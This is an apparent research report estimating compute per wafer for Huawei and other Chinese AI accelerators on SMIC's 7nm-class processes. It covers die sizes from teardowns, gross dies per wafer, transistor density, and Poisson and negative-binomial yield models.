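# Compute per wafer for Chinese AI accelerators made on SMIC's 7nm-class processes

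## Wafers, dies and yield: what determines compute per wafer

Compute per wafer is the total number of arithmetic operations per second that the chips from one silicon wafer can perform. For AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, it links the number of wafers a factory processes to the computing power its customers get. The figure differs a good deal between manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's processors, uses the most advanced equipment on the market. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes accelerators for Huawei and other Chinese companies without the most important piece of that equipment.

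Anyone designing a limit on AI chip production needs to account for how much compute SMIC's wafers carry compared with TSMC's. If governments capped the output of the leading chip factories, or fabs, and SMIC stayed outside the agreement, the amount of compute made outside the cap would depend on the compute per SMIC wafer as well as the number of wafers. A thousand SMIC wafers might carry half the compute of a thousand TSMC wafers, or a twentieth of it.

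### From wafer to finished chip

A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The fab builds circuits on it layer by layer, repeating one rectangular pattern across the surface, and a saw then cuts the disc into rectangles called dies. The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, including faulty ones, is the gross dies per wafer. It depends mainly on the die's area and somewhat on its shape. Large rectangles waste more silicon at the round edge. A single logic die, the kind that does the arithmetic, can reach only about 850 mm², according to the research organisation Epoch AI in its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

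To make an accelerator, a packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies next to memory, usually on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between the parts. Most AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Buyers call the finished package an AI chip, but people in the trade also use "chip" for a single die, so a production figure given in chips may count either packages or dies. A million packages with two logic dies each require two million working logic dies.

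Die yield is the share of gross dies that work well enough to use. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of yield loss. Catastrophic yield loss comes from dies with defective transistors, and parametric yield loss comes from dies whose transistors all switch but which run too slowly or draw too much power. Manufacturers sort dies by test results, a practice called binning, and a company short of good dies can relax the thresholds and accept more variable products. Which dies count as usable is therefore partly a commercial decision, and two yield figures for the same wafer may be based on different thresholds.

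The physical part of the loss depends on defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. A bigger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect, so at the same defect density, an AI accelerator has a lower yield than a phone processor, which has a smaller die.

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. A failure at this stage costs more than a failure on the wafer because the plant loses good logic dies and scarce memory along with the package. Epoch AI points out that larger packages have more chances to fail because they have more parts to join, and that each failure destroys more value.

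Compute per wafer also depends on the speed of each working die, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so the same silicon can do more operations per second. For example, Epoch AI gives 1 PFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) at FP8 and 2 PFLOP/s at FP4 for variants of Huawei's Ascend 950 that share one compute die design. Vendors sometimes also quote "sparse" rates, which count multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. Dense rates exclude these, which makes them fairer for comparing chips. A convenient unit for comparison is the H100-equivalent, the compute of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022 and performs 989 trillion dense FP16 operations per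 second (989 TFLOP/s).

### Printing fine circuits without EUV

Fabs draw circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating and etching transfers the pattern to the layer beneath. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, so EUV can print in one exposure a layer that takes DUV several steps, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and its *Statement regarding additional export controls* dates the restrictions on their sale to 2019. In June 2026, after a report that US officials feared a machine had reached China, ASML said it had never shipped one there, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.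 Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not made a chip as of August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Beijing wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

SMIC therefore relies on immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. According to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*, the relevant ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, resolve features of 38 nm. A line of that width plus an equal gap gives a pitch, or line-to-line distance, of 76 nm. The densest layers of a modern processor need pitches about half that or smaller. Multi-patterning achieves them by building one layer through several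 exposures or etch steps.

In one common version, the fab prints a row of ridges at a pitch the machine can manage, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film off every flat surface. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls for each one, where the film had covered its sides. The pattern now has twice as many lines at half the pitch, and repeating the procedure on the walls halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found signs of both double and quadruple patterning when they cut open a Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The fins that form its transistors have a pitch of about 32 nm, which they think came from halving a printed pitch of 128 nm twice. The lowest metal layer, at 32.5 nm, also appears to use quadruple patterning, and the two layers above it, at 38 and 40 nm, appear to use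 double patterning.

Patel and colleagues write that TSMC used the original 1980i DUV scanner to bring its own 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield. A 7nm process can therefore achieve good results without EUV, but this gets harder as pitches shrink further. SMIC's newest process appears to need quadruple patterning in metal layers where TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7nm generation, does not. Multi-patterning tends to lower yield because each added step brings another chance of misalignment or contamination.

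Even the supply of DUV machines is under some pressure. ASML has needed Dutch licences to export the 1970i and 1980i since September 2024, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* reports that the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would target immersion machines and the servicing of those already in China. The first Chinese immersion machines should reach SMIC in 2026, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), but James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130.

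### What "7nm-class" means

The name of a process does not give the length of anything on the chip. In the SMIC process that Ahmad and Wagner examined, neighbouring transistor gates are 57 nm apart and the tightest metal lines are 32.5 nm apart. A single dimension is also weak evidence of how advanced a process is. Intel's 18A process, whose name suggests 1.8 nm, has shipped with a looser minimum metal pitch of 36 nm, yet it is more advanced by most other measures.

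Transistor density is a better guide, and "7nm-class" is best read as about as dense as the processes TSMC and its rivals sold as 7nm. Density also directly affects compute per wafer, because more transistors per square millimetre leave room for more arithmetic units. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's newest process and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, at roughly 224 million, so a SMIC wafer has about half as many transistors, before accounting for yield losses.

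SMIC calls these processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 rather than using nanometre names, according to *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), which draws on an interview with SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng. Patel and colleagues judged N+2 to be a true 7nm process based on its density. N+3 is harder to classify. Xie describes Chinese logic chips as performing at 7nm and 5nm levels, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), a teardown of the same phone processor, found N+3 significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7nm process. Based on the measurements, N+3 falls between the 7nm and 5nm classes, closer to 7nm.

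### Who makes and who designs the chips

SMIC is the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, with revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2025 and 5.3% of the market, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Most of its business is in older, simpler chips. Its N+2 process became widely known in 2023 through a Huawei phone, and N+3 followed in another at the end of 2025.

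Huawei, the dominant Chinese supplier of AI accelerators, designs the Ascend line. The Ascend 910B has one logic die and the 910C, its most capable model in 2025, has two. SMIC can make these dies on N+2, but many of those in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, so Huawei's sales are not a direct measure of SMIC's output. The Ascend 950, the 2026 flagship, also has two dies, which are made on N+3 according to Epoch AI. Its successors are due in 2027, starting with the 960DT in the first quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

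Cambricon, the second large designer, sells AI accelerators to Chinese internet companies, and Ahmad and Wagner mention ByteDance as an expected customer. Other designers are waiting behind these two for SMIC's 7nm capacity, which Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider a more immediate constraint than design skill. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may ease the shortage somewhat, as heise expects it to process several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so an exemption for SMIC's technology could extend beyond SMIC's own fabs.

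### The formula

Three factors give the compute on a wafer:

compute per wafer = gross dies per wafer × die yield × FLOP/s per working die

As an example with invented round numbers, suppose a wafer holds 100 gross dies, half of them work, and each working die performs 400 TFLOP/s at dense FP16. Before packaging, the wafer provides 100 × 0.5 × 400 = 20,000 TFLOP/s, or about 20 H100-equivalents. If each package takes two dies, the 50 good dies fill 25 packages, and a packaging yield of 80% leaves 20 working accelerators of 800 TFLOP/s each. Their total is 16,000 TFLOP/s, or about 16 H100-equivalents. A fab starting 10,000 such wafers a month would add roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents a month once the chips had been packaged.

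Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the true die yield were 25%, the wafer would provide about 8 H100-equivalents after packaging instead of 16.

The factors also depend on one another. Halving the area of a die roughly doubles the number that fit on a wafer and, for the same design style, roughly halves the FLOP/s of each, so compute per wafer would change little if there were no defects. With defects, smaller dies give more compute per wafer because each defect spoils less silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei cut the area of its logic dies by about 40% between the 910C and the 950.

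The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how much compute an extra wafer adds, because a working die without memory adds none. Epoch AI regards HBM, rather than logic wafers, as the binding constraint on Huawei's production in 2026.

SMIC publishes company-wide results but none of the three factors for N+2 or N+3. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports a utilisation rate of 93.7% for the preceding quarter. These figures combine AI accelerators with everything else the company makes, and a fab can have high utilisation but low yield.

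Outsiders have to estimate each factor separately. Laboratories can open finished packages and measure the logic die, which lets them calculate the gross dies per wafer to within a few percent. Huawei's specifications list peak FLOP/s, which outsiders can check by running benchmarks on real hardware. Die yield is by far the least certain of the three, because nobody outside the companies can observe the rejected dies. Estimates come from statistical models of defects and from journalists, analysts and officials, whose information is often second-hand. Packaging yield has the same problem. Shipment counts offer a partial check on the factors multiplied together, provided one knows how many wafers were used and which of the dies SMIC made.

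## What chip teardowns show: die size, maker and dies per wafer

In a teardown, analysts open a finished chip and measure the area of the die inside, which is needed to calculate gross dies per wafer. A teardown can also show which company made the die and on which process. Laboratories found that TSMC, rather than SMIC, made the dies in the older Huawei accelerators they have opened.

### Measuring a die and identifying its maker

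An analyst starts by examining the outside of the package. In *MediaTek Dimensity 9500*, a teardown of a phone processor, Kurnal (2025) read part of the printed code as an assembly date, week 21 of 2025, then removed the package and measured a die of 12.92 by 10.88 mm, or about 141 mm². The assembly date is weak evidence of when the die was made, because a company can store dies for a year or more before packaging them.

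A die's measured area depends slightly on whether the analyst includes the thin margin of silicon outside the die seal, a protective ring around the circuits. In *Chinese semiconductor industry*, forum user huemens quotes TechInsights measurements that put one Huawei phone die at 107.4 mm² within the seal and 110.8 mm² in full, a difference of 3%. The larger figure is the right one for counting dies per wafer because the margin takes up wafer area too.

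To identify a chip's maker, analysts cut slices thin enough for an electron microscope and measure the spacing of the transistors and wires, which differs from one fab's process to another's. Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's N+3 with a MediaTek chip that they knew came from TSMC's N6. Both have gates 57 nm apart, but in the second-lowest metal layer, N+3 has three wires for every two gates, at a pitch of 38 nm, while N6 has one wire per gate. TSMC has used the three-to-two ratio on other processes, so analysts need several such dimensions together to identify the maker.

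### The dies in the Ascend 910, 910B and 910C

Huawei's first data-centre accelerator, the Ascend 910, has a 456 mm² compute die that TSMC made on N7+, its first process to use EUV. TechInsights found that the input and output circuits are on a separate 168 mm² die, probably made on an older, cheaper process. Dies made on an older process take no space on the most advanced wafers, so only the compute die matters for compute per wafer.

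The 910B's compute die is 46% larger than the 910's. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives dimensions from Kurnal's die photographs of 14.6 by 31.25 mm for the 910 and 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 666 mm², for the 910B. The 910B die appears to have 25 AI cores, compared with 32 on the 910. A 910C contains two 910B dies, for a total of about 1,330 mm² of compute silicon.

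Later teardowns that identified the maker of the 910B contradicted the early assumption that it was SMIC. Observers had made that assumption to explain why the chip had more area but fewer cores. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely cause was a SMIC process less dense than N7+. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also assumed the chip was made in China, and suggested that low yield or scarce capacity had led Huawei either to switch off cores on a similar-sized die or to use a smaller one. The photographs rule out a smaller die but are much weaker evidence of who made the chip.

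### Counting the dies on a wafer

The standard estimate needs only the wafer's diameter d and the die's area S:

gross dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, which is the number of dies the wafer would yield if no silicon were wasted. The second term corrects for incomplete dies around the rim by dividing the wafer's circumference by √(2S), the diagonal of a square die of area S. For a 300 mm wafer and the 910B's 666 mm² die, the first term is 106.1 and the second is 25.8, which leaves about 80 whole dies, almost a quarter fewer than with no waste.

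The estimate can be off by a few dies because the 910B die is rectangular. If the fab leaves the outer 3 mm of the wafer empty and allows 0.1 mm between dies for the saw, a grid of 21.32 by 31.22 mm rectangles yields 85 whole dies with a die at the centre of the wafer, and 80 with a corner there. The standard figure of 80 is therefore reasonable and perhaps slightly low.

The bank Morgan Stanley has published two counts for this die. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports the earlier one, 78 dies per SMIC wafer, which is enough for 39 of Huawei's 910Cs. *China's AI Accelerators*, published in April 2026 by the bank's Chan, Yu and colleagues, gives 80. The 2.5% difference is negligible beside the uncertainty about yield. Chan and colleagues probably used the same formula as above, because nearly all their counts for 18 different accelerators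 equal its result rounded down, so the agreement with the formula is not independent confirmation. One of the exceptions looks like a mistake. They give 142 dies per wafer for both a 400 mm² and a 500 mm² die from the Chinese designer Iluvatar, when the larger one should come to about 112.

The table applies the formula to the main Huawei chips and to Nvidia's H100. The last column assumes that every die works, so it is an upper limit on output.

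| Chip | Compute dies and area | Gross dies per wafer | Packages per wafer if all dies worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | one of 456 mm² | 124 | 124 |
| Ascend 910B | one of 666 mm² | 80 | 80 |
| Ascend 910C | two of 666 mm² | 80 | 40 |
| Ascend 950, area from Epoch AI | two of 400 mm² | 143 | 71 |
| Ascend 950, area from Chan and colleagues | two of 480 mm² | 117 | 58 |
| Nvidia H100 | one of 814 mm² | 63 | 63 |

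Smaller dies also waste less silicon at the wafer's edge. Whole dies cover about 574 cm² of a wafer at 400 mm² each, 535 cm² at 666 mm² and 517 cm² at 814 mm². Even with no defects, a wafer of 400 mm² dies would therefore have 7% more usable silicon than a wafer of 666 mm² 910B dies.

Cambricon's dies are about as large as Huawei's older ones. Chan and colleagues estimate a die area of 650 mm² for the MLU580, which Cambricon has moved to a domestic fab. They expect the upcoming MLU690 to use two dies of that size. A wafer holds about 82 such dies.

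### The disputed size of the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950 matters most for estimates of current output, and its die size is the least certain. Epoch AI puts it at two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, and Chan and colleagues at two of 480 mm². Neither figure comes with a measurement, and Chan and colleagues mark their data on the 950PR, the first version on sale, as their own estimates. According to Epoch AI, an image said to show the 950PR has two compute dies in the middle, with what look like input/output dies beside them. The image supports the number of compute dies but not their area.

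As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public measurement of the 950PR's die. Ahmad and Wagner said in June that teardowns of Ascend chips were still to come. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) described the 950PR's architecture and benchmarked its computing and memory performance in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, but die size cannot be worked out from speed tests.

The choice between the two area estimates changes the number of gross dies per wafer by 23%. Huawei's published speed for the chip is the same either way, so compute per wafer before defects also changes by 23%. Accounting for defects widens the gap. By either estimate, the dies are much smaller than the 910C's.

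### TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

TechInsights (2025) analysed the 910B's package and die in 2024 and finished its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) had already reported that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* cites TechInsights' analysis of the 910C for the same finding. TSMC responded that the die was the one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a more recent product, and that it had since stopped making and selling such dies.

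US export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, so Huawei bought TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues put the purchases at about $500 million and 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. The two figures are reasonably consistent. At $11,000 per wafer, the price Chan and colleagues assume for the 910B, $500 million buys about 45,000 wafers with 3.6 million gross dies, and 2.9 million is about 80% of those. According to an April 2025 rumour that Patel and colleagues could not verify, Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through a different intermediary.

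*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) described this stock as a "die bank" that had kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its own production. Huawei could use the dies in either the 910B or the 910C. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026.

The stock of TSMC dies makes sales of the 910C a poor guide to SMIC's output. A million 910Cs contain two million dies. SMIC would have needed at least 25,000 wafers to make them all, and considerably more after yield losses, but none if they had all come from the stock. Teardowns cannot show what share SMIC made, because laboratories open only a few chips and those may come from early batches. Dividing Huawei's sales by SMIC's wafers therefore risks counting TSMC's dies as SMIC's and overstating SMIC's yield.

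Sales figures could also make SMIC's yield look lower than it is, because they leave out working dies stored until memory is available. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could turn into accelerators, because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory. The size of either error is unknown, so the two may not cancel out.

If every 910B that laboratories traced had a TSMC die, the 666 mm² die that Kurnal photographed may well have come from TSMC too. No one has published a measurement of an Ascend die known to come from SMIC. An N+2 version probably has a similar area, since heise describes N+2 as reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7. But Huawei would have had to adapt the layout, so the die could be somewhat larger or smaller.

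Sales of the Ascend 950 should be better evidence because its compute die is a new design, so Huawei cannot build the chip from the old stock. Chan and colleagues appear to make the same distinction in their cost model, which adds a 20% import markup to the 910B and 910C but not to the 950PR.

### Transistor density on N+2 and N+3

The best public evidence about SMIC's newest process, N+3, comes from a phone processor, Huawei's Kirin 9030. heise reports that TechInsights ground down the chip to examine its transistors and concluded that N+3 falls short of 5nm. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs how SMIC builds the chip, layer by layer. Ahmad and Wagner, who measured the same processor, are the public source for actual densities.

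The density estimate starts from standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. It combines the areas of two common cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a circuit that stores one bit at 40%. The cells on N+3 are 228 nm high with gates 57 nm apart, which gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre.

Cell height and gate spacing also give an approximate density for N+2. Its cells are 252 nm high and its gates about 63 nm apart, so a cell of the same design occupies 22% more area, which implies about 93 million transistors per square millimetre. As a check, the same scaling applied to N6, whose cells are 240 nm high and gates 57 nm apart, reproduces the 107.7 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculate for it.

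| Process | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5 | about 138 |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 |

The N5 value comes from Ahmad and Wagner, who consider TSMC's 5nm process about equal to a hypothetical SMIC successor with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The value for N3P, the process used to make Nvidia's Rubin, comes from Epoch AI. By these figures, N+3 has about 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than N5, and N+2 has about a third fewer.

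Circuits shrank between SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes by roughly the 18% that the cell dimensions predict. A mid-sized processor core with almost the same architecture takes up about 22% less area in the Kirin 9030, made on N+3, than in the Kirin 9020, made on N+2. A block of cache memory takes up 18% less. Better layout likely accounts for the core's additional reduction.

If an entire 910B die on N+2 shrank by 18%, it would still measure about 545 mm² on N+3. Both estimates for the 950 are well below that, so the new process can explain only part of the reduction. Huawei must also have put less on each compute die or packed the circuits more tightly. It could have put less on each one by moving input and output circuits to separate dies, as the image of the 950PR suggests.

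These densities are upper limits for particular types of circuit, not averages for a finished die. In the Kirin 9030's largest shared cache, the actual memory density is 66% of the theoretical maximum because the memory cells need supporting circuits around them. Results also vary widely with the counting method. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's roadmap starts from 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, while Ahmad and Wagner obtain 113.4 million for the same generation. A comparison between companies therefore needs to use the same method for both.

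Stacking will widen that discrepancy. Huawei has begun to stack one layer of logic on another in the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip whose teardown Bùi describes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. A stacked chip has more transistors per square millimetre of package, but each layer takes up its own wafer area, so dividing the wafer's area by the chip's visible footprint would overstate how many chips a wafer can supply. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first stacked Ascend accelerator until 2030.

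### Why a teardown cannot measure yield

Teardowns cannot show how many dies on a wafer work, because every chip that reaches a laboratory has already passed the manufacturer's tests. A working 910B die looks the same whether its wafer produced 20 working dies or 70, so opening more chips does not help.

A cross-section can at most suggest why yields might be low. The fins in N+3's transistors are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, against 7.8 times for N6, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Taller and narrower fins switch current better but are more fragile and harder to make uniformly. The trenches in the lowest metal layer also narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. These features make it likely that SMIC loses more dies than TSMC does on N6, but nobody can convert them into a percentage. Spare or disabled cores suggest that the designer expected defects, but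 they don't show how many dies were unusable.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) forecast that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because DUV's limits and the newness of the process would cause low yields on large dies. TechInsights based this forecast on a phone chip of about 140 mm², roughly a fifth the area of a 910B die. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei already had the Ascend 950PR in mass production on N+3 at the beginning of 2026, so SMIC can evidently make working dies of 400 mm² or more on the process. The yield could still be low if Huawei has no other supplier and is willing to pay for the wasted silicon.

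## What defect models predict for large dies made without EUV

A defect model calculates die yield from the die's area and the density of fatal defects on the wafer. Nobody outside SMIC knows its defect density, so a model alone can't determine an accelerator's yield. But it can estimate that yield from the yield of a phone processor made on the same process. It can also estimate SMIC's defect density from a reported yield.

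### The Poisson model

The simplest model assumes that defects are points, that each one ruins the die it lands on, and that they fall independently of one another, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) sets out. Let A be the die's area in square centimetres and D the defect density, so that the average die has A·D defects. Now divide the die into n patches, each too small to hold more than one defect. A patch has a defect with probability A·D/n, and the die works only if every patch is clean, which has probability (1 − A·D/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches

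Y = exp(−A·D)

Because die area is in the exponent, doubling it squares the yield, so a process that yields 50% on a 300 mm² die yields 25% on a 600 mm² die. A yield figure therefore means little without the die size. Before mass production of its 5nm process, TSMC reported an average yield of 80% on a test chip, but AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* notes that the yield would be much lower for a die as large as a phone processor.

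### From a phone processor to an accelerator

Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2. If 70% of these dies work, the defect density is −ln(0.70)/1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die would yield exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 910B's 666 mm² die. For the Ascend 950's die, it gives 29% if the area is 480 mm² or 35% if it is 400 mm².

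The 70% Kirin yield is Epoch AI's illustrative assumption, not a measurement, and the predicted 910B yield is very sensitive to it. The 910B die has 4.86 times the area of the Kirin, so its predicted yield is the Kirin's yield raised to the power of 4.86. Increasing the assumed Kirin yield from 60% to 80% therefore increases the predicted 910B yield from 8% to 34%, about a factor of four.

The calculation also assumes that phone chips and accelerators have the same defect density. By 2019, TSMC was reporting separate defect densities for mobile chips and for high-performance chips of 250 mm² or more, according to WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*. For the Ascend 950, the process differs too, since its dies are made on N+3 and the Kirin 9020 is made on N+2.

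Some losses do not depend on die area. MIT OpenCourseWare accounts for these by multiplying the yield by a separate factor, which covers problems such as a process drifting out of its limits across part of a wafer. If such problems ruin 15% of dies of any size, random defects explain less of the Kirin's assumed 30% loss. The implied defect density then falls to 0.14, and the predicted yield of the 910B die rises from 18% to 33%.

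### Why clustered defects favour large dies

Real defects tend to cluster. Engineers found as early as 1964 that the Poisson formula gave much too low a yield for large chips, according to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan. When several defects land on one die, only the first does any harm, so more of the other dies work. UMBC's *Economics* lecture slides give an example of a 22-die wafer with 12 working dies when the defects are spread out and 17 when they are clustered.

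Defect clustering changes the predicted yield of large dies more than that of small ones. If half of a wafer has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and the other half has 0.5, the average is 0.3. Using that average in the Poisson formula gives a yield of 14% for a 666 mm² die. Calculating each half separately gives 51% and 4%, which average to 27%. For the 137 mm² Kirin, the two methods give 66% and 69%.

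Murphy's model builds this variation into the formula. It treats the defect density as a quantity that varies from place to place and averages the Poisson yield over its distribution. If the distribution is a symmetrical triangle running from zero to twice the mean density D, the average works out as

Y = [(1 − exp(−A·D)) / (A·D)]²

The negative binomial model uses a more flexible distribution, the gamma distribution, and adds a cluster parameter α:

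Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A low α means that defects cluster strongly. At α = 1 the yield is 1/(1 + A·D), and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson model. Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values from 0.3 to 7 and consider clustering negligible above 4 or 5. MIT OpenCourseWare gives 1.5 to 2 for memory chips and microprocessors. The model has long been an industry standard, and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), which compares the costs of single-die and multi-die chips, uses it.

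The table shows the yields that each model predicts after fitting it to the same assumed 70% for the Kirin.

| Die area | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950, lower estimate) | 35% | 38% | 41% |
| 480 mm² (Ascend 950, higher estimate) | 29% | 32% | 35% |
| 666 mm² (Ascend 910B) | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 17% | 22% |

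For the 910B die, the choice of model changes the prediction by almost half. Even if the 70% is right, 18% is better treated as the low end of a range than as a central estimate, because no one has published a cluster parameter for SMIC.

### Working back from a yield to a defect density

The formulas can also be solved for defect density, D. For Poisson, D = −ln(Y)/A. For the negative binomial, Semiconductor Digest gives D = (Y^(−1/α) − 1)·α/A. The next table uses the three models to calculate the defect densities implied by possible yields of the 666 mm² die. Its last column uses the Poisson defect density to predict the Kirin's yield.

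| Yield of the 666 mm² die | D, Poisson | D, Murphy | D, negative binomial, α = 2 | Kirin yield, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 83% |

A poor accelerator yield is therefore compatible with a healthy phone business on the same process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* makes the same point about the Kirin 9000S, an earlier phone chip. SMIC's success in supplying chips for Huawei's phones is weak evidence about its accelerator yield, because Huawei could keep selling phones whether the phone chips yielded 72% or 83%.

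A defect density also depends on the model used to calculate it. For the same wafer at a yield of 20%, one formula gives 0.24 defects per square centimetre and another gives 0.37, so densities from different companies may not be directly comparable.

TSMC's history gives some idea of the defect density a good process can achieve. *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC's 7nm process, N7, had 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. Its 5nm process, N5, had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, soon after entering volume production, which was lower than N7 at the same age. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that the company's 2nm process, two quarters before mass production, had a lower defect density than its 3nm, 5nm and 7nm processes at that stage.

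At 0.09 defects per cm², the Poisson model predicts a 55% yield for a 666 mm² die, about three times the 18% implied by the Kirin assumption. Cutress describes anything below 0.5 as usually good, a rule of thumb that suits small chips. At 0.5, half of the Kirin dies would work, but fewer than 4% of the 910B dies would.

The only public figure for SMIC's defect density is hearsay. In 2023 Patel and colleagues reported a claim from sources in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per cm², roughly twice the density of TSMC's N5 and N6. Patel and colleagues also noted that the transistors and lower metal layers in TechInsights' images looked fairly clean, which they would not expect from a low-yield process. At 0.14 defects per cm², the 910B die would have a yield of about 39%.

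### How multi-patterning adds defects

A wafer's defect density is the sum of the defects that each manufacturing step adds, so a longer process has a higher density unless its steps are cleaner. ASML has counted nine steps for a 7nm process with EUV and 34 with DUV, according to TrendForce. A complete process has far more steps than that, so the count presumably covers only the work that EUV replaces. ASML also has an interest in the comparison because it sells the EUV machines. As an illustration with an invented figure, if each of the 25 extra steps added 0.002 defects per square centimetre, together they would add 0.05. This would reduce the number of working dies by 7% for the Kirin and 28% for the 910B.

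Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, show where the steps come from. They simulated one layer of a 7nm process, a pattern of tiny contact holes, in which some gaps are only 42 nm wide. In their scheme, holes less than 110 nm apart can't share an exposure, so the software divides the pattern among four masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each exposure. The fab then builds the layer as follows:

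1. It deposits an insulating layer and, on top of it, a hard film that will store the pattern from each exposure.
2. It adds a carbon-based film, a protective film and a light-sensitive coating, and exposes the coating through the first mask.
3. It etches the pattern into the protective film, lines the openings with a thin layer to narrow them, and etches that layer off the bottom of each hole.
4. It etches the pattern down into the hard film and burns off what remains of the carbon-based film.
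5. It coats the wafer again and repeats the cycle with the other three masks, until the hard film holds all four sets of holes.

The fab must line up each new exposure with the holes already in the film. An error in the position of a feature's edge is called an edge placement error. The margin for this error has shrunk to single-digit nanometres at advanced processes, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up*, while the added steps have increased the total error.

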